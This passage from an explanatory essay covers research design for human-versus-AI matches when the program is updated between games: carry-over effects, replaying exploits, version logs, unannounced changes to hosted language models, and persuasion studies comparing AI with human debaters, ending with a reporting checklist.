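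The main danger is *carry-over*, in which an effect of the first treatment lasts into the second period. Suppose new players face both versions in random order, and the true win rates against people with no practice are 70% for the original and 71% for the update. Players who face the original first learn things that lower the update's win rate by 5 points. Players who face the update first learn less that is useful, and lower the original's win rate by only 1 point.

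| Order of play | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Original first | 70% | 66% |
| Updated first | 69% | 71% |
| Average | 69.5% | 68.5% |

The averages make the updated version look 1 point weaker, although it is 1 point stronger. *Recommendations for a Complete Reporting of Statistical Methods in Veterinary Pharmacology* warns that researchers may have to discard the second period in such cases. Doing so here gives the right answer, 71% against 70%, but wastes half the games.

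Drug researchers can often wait between treatments until the first drug has left the body, a gap called a washout. A washout won't make a player forget an exploit. A closer parallel is a treatment that changes an animal permanently, such as a vaccine, where *Best Practices for Microbiome Study Design in Companion Animal Research* says carry-over is certain. Instead of using a washout, some single-patient trials ignore the first results after each switch, but *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* points out that this relies on untestable assumptions about how long carry-over lasts.

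Because a player is new only once, it is safer to test each new player against only one version. Experienced players have already done most of their learning, so they can reasonably play both versions if the test games are few and the order is random. The organisers should also withhold the game records until the test is over, so that players don't study one version between games against the other.

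### Keeping old versions and mixing them in

These study designs require an old version of the program that still runs. Developers need to save its parameters, code, stored moves and search settings. They also need to give it the same computing power as before, because an archived copy on faster computers may search more deeply than the one people practised against. For a video game, they also need the version of the game the program was trained on. Storage costs little compared with training, but someone has to keep the old software working.

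Once the old version is available, organisers can mix it with the new one in the same session without telling players which they are facing. A player who is tired or gambling on the final day will be tired or gambling against both versions, so the difference between the versions' results is much better evidence of what the update did. In a match the size of the Libratus contest, the original version could have played a quarter of each day's hands, or 1,500. The drawbacks are that the current version plays fewer hands and players get more practice against the old one.

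Players may recognise the versions, as people recognised some of AlphaStar's anonymous accounts. To check, organisers can ask players after each game which version they think they faced. If a player faces two versions 50 times each and cannot tell them apart, they should guess right about 50 times in 100, with a standard deviation of 5, so 65 correct guesses would suggest that they recognise the versions. Recognition is sometimes unavoidable, because a player whose favourite exploit fails learns something about the version as well as about the exploit.

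Hiding the versions also makes them harder to study. Someone who loses with a new idea cannot tell whether the idea was bad or was tried on the wrong version. Organisers can avoid this by labelling the versions during practice and hiding the labels only in test games.

### Bringing in fresh players late

Late in a match, an updated program may beat experienced players because it is more skilful or because it is new to them. Testing both versions against fresh players helps distinguish these explanations, since neither version is familiar to those players. In the two-by-two example, the program gained 18 points from the update against experienced players but only 1 against fresh ones, so the update did not make it much more skilful in general.

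Researchers who study ageing face a related problem. People who repeat a memory test get better at taking it even as their memory declines, so their scores can stay level. *Practice Effects in Mild Cognitive Impairment Increase Reversion Rates* describes a solution. Researchers recruit newcomers at the follow-up and match them to the returning participants by age and other characteristics. After adjusting for dropouts, they calculate the practice effect as the difference between the two groups' scores, which works even if everyone's scores have fallen. Returning players in a match may also be tired, so they would need to rest before a similar comparison.

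Players may improve in a match because they have got used to the software or to an opponent that never speaks, rather than because they have learned about the program. *Practice effects persist over two decades of cognitive testing* makes a similar distinction, separating memory of a test's content from lower anxiety, familiarity with the setting and test-taking strategy. A warm-up against an unrelated program would remove some of this general practice effect. *Study protocol for “In-vehicle sensors to detect changes in cognition”* similarly uses each driver's second test as the baseline, because the largest practice gain usually comes between the first and second tests.

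Fresh players may be hard to find, and those who followed the event may already know the exploits. Organisers can recruit more people than they need at the start, hold some back at random, and pay them not to follow the match. If only four or five suitable experts exist, this would leave too few for the main event. Organisers might then have to use somewhat weaker players, whose results would be less informative about how the program performs against the best.

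### Replaying recorded exploits

Replaying a recorded exploit against each saved version shows when that exploit stopped working, and it needs no human players. If the program randomises its moves, the test needs many repetitions. An exploit that wins 60 times in 100 against Monday's version and 10 times in 100 against Tuesday's has clearly become much less effective.

Replaying a complete recorded game is often useless, because the program may answer differently as early as the third move, and the rest of the recorded moves would then no longer make sense. It is usually better to start from a saved position shortly before the exploit takes effect and let a person or an attacking program play on from there.

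*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language-model systems safely, recommends testing every update on a fixed set of old cases and a fresh set of new ones. It also suggests a simple measure of how much a system has changed:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x}\,[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

Here *x* is a test case, and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of response that version *t* gives to it. If two versions of a game program choose different actions in 30 of 200 saved positions, *D* is 15%. Developers can then look at those 30 positions, but *D* does not measure whether the new choices are better.

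Counting how often two versions of a program choose different moves misses changes within a category. If a poker program raises by $300 before an update and by $900 after it, a count that records only "raise" will show no difference. The count can also suggest a change when there was none. A program that chooses between two moves with equal probability will choose a different move from an identical copy half the time. Developers should therefore compare the old version with itself first, or compare the probabilities each version assigns to the moves.

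As with KataGo, it takes a fresh attack on the repaired version to find out whether a variation of the exploit still works.

### Fixed rules and version logs

If developers fix the update rule before the event, the results apply to a process that other people can repeat. But the developers must then leave any unexpected fault alone, even an embarrassing one. They could instead allow emergency repairs and report the games played after them separately. A rule can also be less fixed than it looks if someone must judge whether a new strategy is good enough to install.

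Researchers can also make the change themselves. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), ten people played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players decide each round whether to cooperate or betray each other. They faced an opponent with a fixed strategy, one that switched strategy once, and a language model. Because the researchers knew when the switch happened, they could measure how quickly people adapted to it. People adapted more slowly than the best language model but cooperated more in the long run. The sample was small, so this result is tentative. A match could use the same method by changing one known part of a program at a known time.

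A version log should record when each change was made, what changed and why, and which version played each game. An analyst can then group the games by version instead of by day. Keeping a log takes little work, but one that omits small changes can leave out a change that mattered to a player.

Publishing the log during the match would reveal to players which exploits the developers had noticed. Developers can keep the log private until the match ends and publish its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, each night. If anyone rewrote the log later, its hash would no longer match the published one.

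### Language models that change behind the same name

Language models, programs that generate text, now serve as opponents in games and negotiations, and as persuaders in experiments. Researchers often use *hosted* models, which run on the provider's computers. The researchers send each request, with the model's name, to an address called an endpoint.

A model's name may refer to one dated version or to whichever version the provider currently prefers. *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's 2023 explanation that customers could ask for gpt-4-0314, which would stay the same, or for gpt-4, which pointed to the latest version. Another post, *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies* (2023), reproduces a notice that OpenAI planned to switch gpt-3.5-turbo from a June version to a November one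 on 11 December. A switch like that during a study would give participants a different opponent, even if the researchers changed nothing in their own code. Short names are still used this way. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, gpt-5.6 has pointed to gpt-5.6-sol since July 2026.

A dated version solves this problem only while the provider keeps it running. In *Clarification needed*, a developer quotes OpenAI's notice that it will shut down four dated GPT-5 models on 10 December 2026. After that, researchers who depend on OpenAI's service can't bring experienced participants back to play against the original version.

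A provider can also change what users get under a dated model name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, parameter compression and changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) adds changes to safety rules and hardware, and mentions routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests.

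In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, asked for a single token (a word or part of one) in reply, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its most likely first tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so they compared averages over successive 24-hour periods and counted only very large shifts.

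The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven of the ten providers. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Experimenters who use an open-weight model therefore can't be sure of a stable opponent unless they run their own copy.

Endpoints changed an average of 0.86 times per year. If changes occur at random, a four-week study using one endpoint would have about a 6% chance of encountering one. At Fireworks, the provider with the highest rate, the chance would be about 16%.

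These figures are uncertain because no provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius told Chauvin and colleagues that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new equipment, and at least one of the shifts was probably superficial. But hourly checks would cost only about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, so researchers could easily run them alongside a study's sessions. The main obstacle is that many endpoints don't return the probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, did so.

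A chatbot that stores notes on a participant and uses them the following week is an updated program, even if its model stays the same.

### Three persuasion studies

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after talking to an AI or a person, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had cash incentives and time to prepare.

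In the first experiment, the AI shifted opinions by 6.0 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. Forty-three debaters then had about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise with the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said in their place. When they returned, the AI's advantage was 4.1 points. Learning may not account for the whole 1.9-point reduction, because the researchers estimated the AI's effect separately for each experiment and not all the debaters came back. A comparison of the debaters' persuasiveness before and after coaching found an improvement of only 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The debaters may have learned something useful, but the result doesn't establish that they did, since the interval includes zero.

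Hackenburg and colleagues used six models from four companies over the course of the project, so the AI side was not a single frozen program. In the main text, they give product names, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without dated versions, and report no check for unannounced changes to the models.

One condition changed every day by design. To see whether the AI's advantage came from writing so much, the researchers limited it to the speed and message length of the debaters. The models followed length instructions only loosely, so each day the researchers set a new target:

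$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here *Ē* is the debaters' average message length, *M̄*ₜ is the model's average so far, and *p*ₜ is the share of the conversations already collected. If the debaters averaged 51 words and the model had averaged 57 by the halfway point, its new target would be (51 − 28.5)/0.5 = 45 words. The target changed with the length of the model's messages, not with participants' arguments, so adjusting it did not fix weaknesses that people had found. With these limits, the AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters.

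The people the AI was trying to persuade had little chance to adapt to it. They averaged 2.7 conversations each, including conversations with human persuaders and non-political control chats. In the first three experiments they could return only to discuss a different issue, and in the fourth they took part only once. The analysis adjusts for the number of earlier conversations, but it makes the same adjustment for AI and human persuaders, so it can't show whether people became more resistant to the AI in particular. The AI's advantage also appeared in first sessions, so it did not depend on people coming back. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test repeated conversations.

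Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave the exact version of their main model, claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022. Participants answered ten quiz questions in one session while a persuader argued for a right or wrong answer. On the first question, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human persuader's. The rate for Claude then fell by about 1 point per question while the rate for human persuaders stayed level, so the gap was about 4 points by the tenth question.

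Claude is unlikely to have changed during a ten-question quiz, so the decline probably came from the participants. It was steepest when Claude argued for wrong answers. After participants had apparently caught it doing so, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. They may have learned to distrust it, although more sceptical people were also more likely to catch it. Liu and colleagues had not planned these analyses, but the results suggest that people can start adapting to a language model within a single session, which a study with one conversation per person would miss.

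In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) assigned each participant one of four models and one topic, such as climate change, for four weekly conversations in spring 2025. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the website encouraged them to challenge it. This design is much closer to a repeated match. But the researchers describe the models by product names such as GPT-4o and Mistral Large, so a change in someone's responses between the first week and the fourth could have come from the person or from an unannounced update. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations, and those who stayed may have reacted differently from those who left. Dated model versions, daily checks for changes in the models and a group of newcomers in the fourth week would have made the data much better evidence of human adaptation.

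### A checklist for reporting a match

- **Version:** Identify the exact version that played each game, including its code, search settings and computing power. For a language model, give the dated name, system prompt and any memory of earlier sessions.
- **Changes:** List every change with its time and reason, and publish any update rule along with the date the developers fixed it.
- **Stability:** For a hosted model, report how often the researchers checked for unannounced changes and what they found.
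- **Players:** Give each person's earlier practice, their games in order, and any games or sessions they abandoned.
- **Information:** Explain whether players knew which opponent was the machine and which version they faced, what records they could study, and whether they could talk to each other.
- **Results:** Report scores and margins of error for each version and session as well as the total.
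- **Repairs:** Report replays of old exploits separately from new attempts to find weaknesses.
- **Access:** State which versions still run, who can play them, and for how long.
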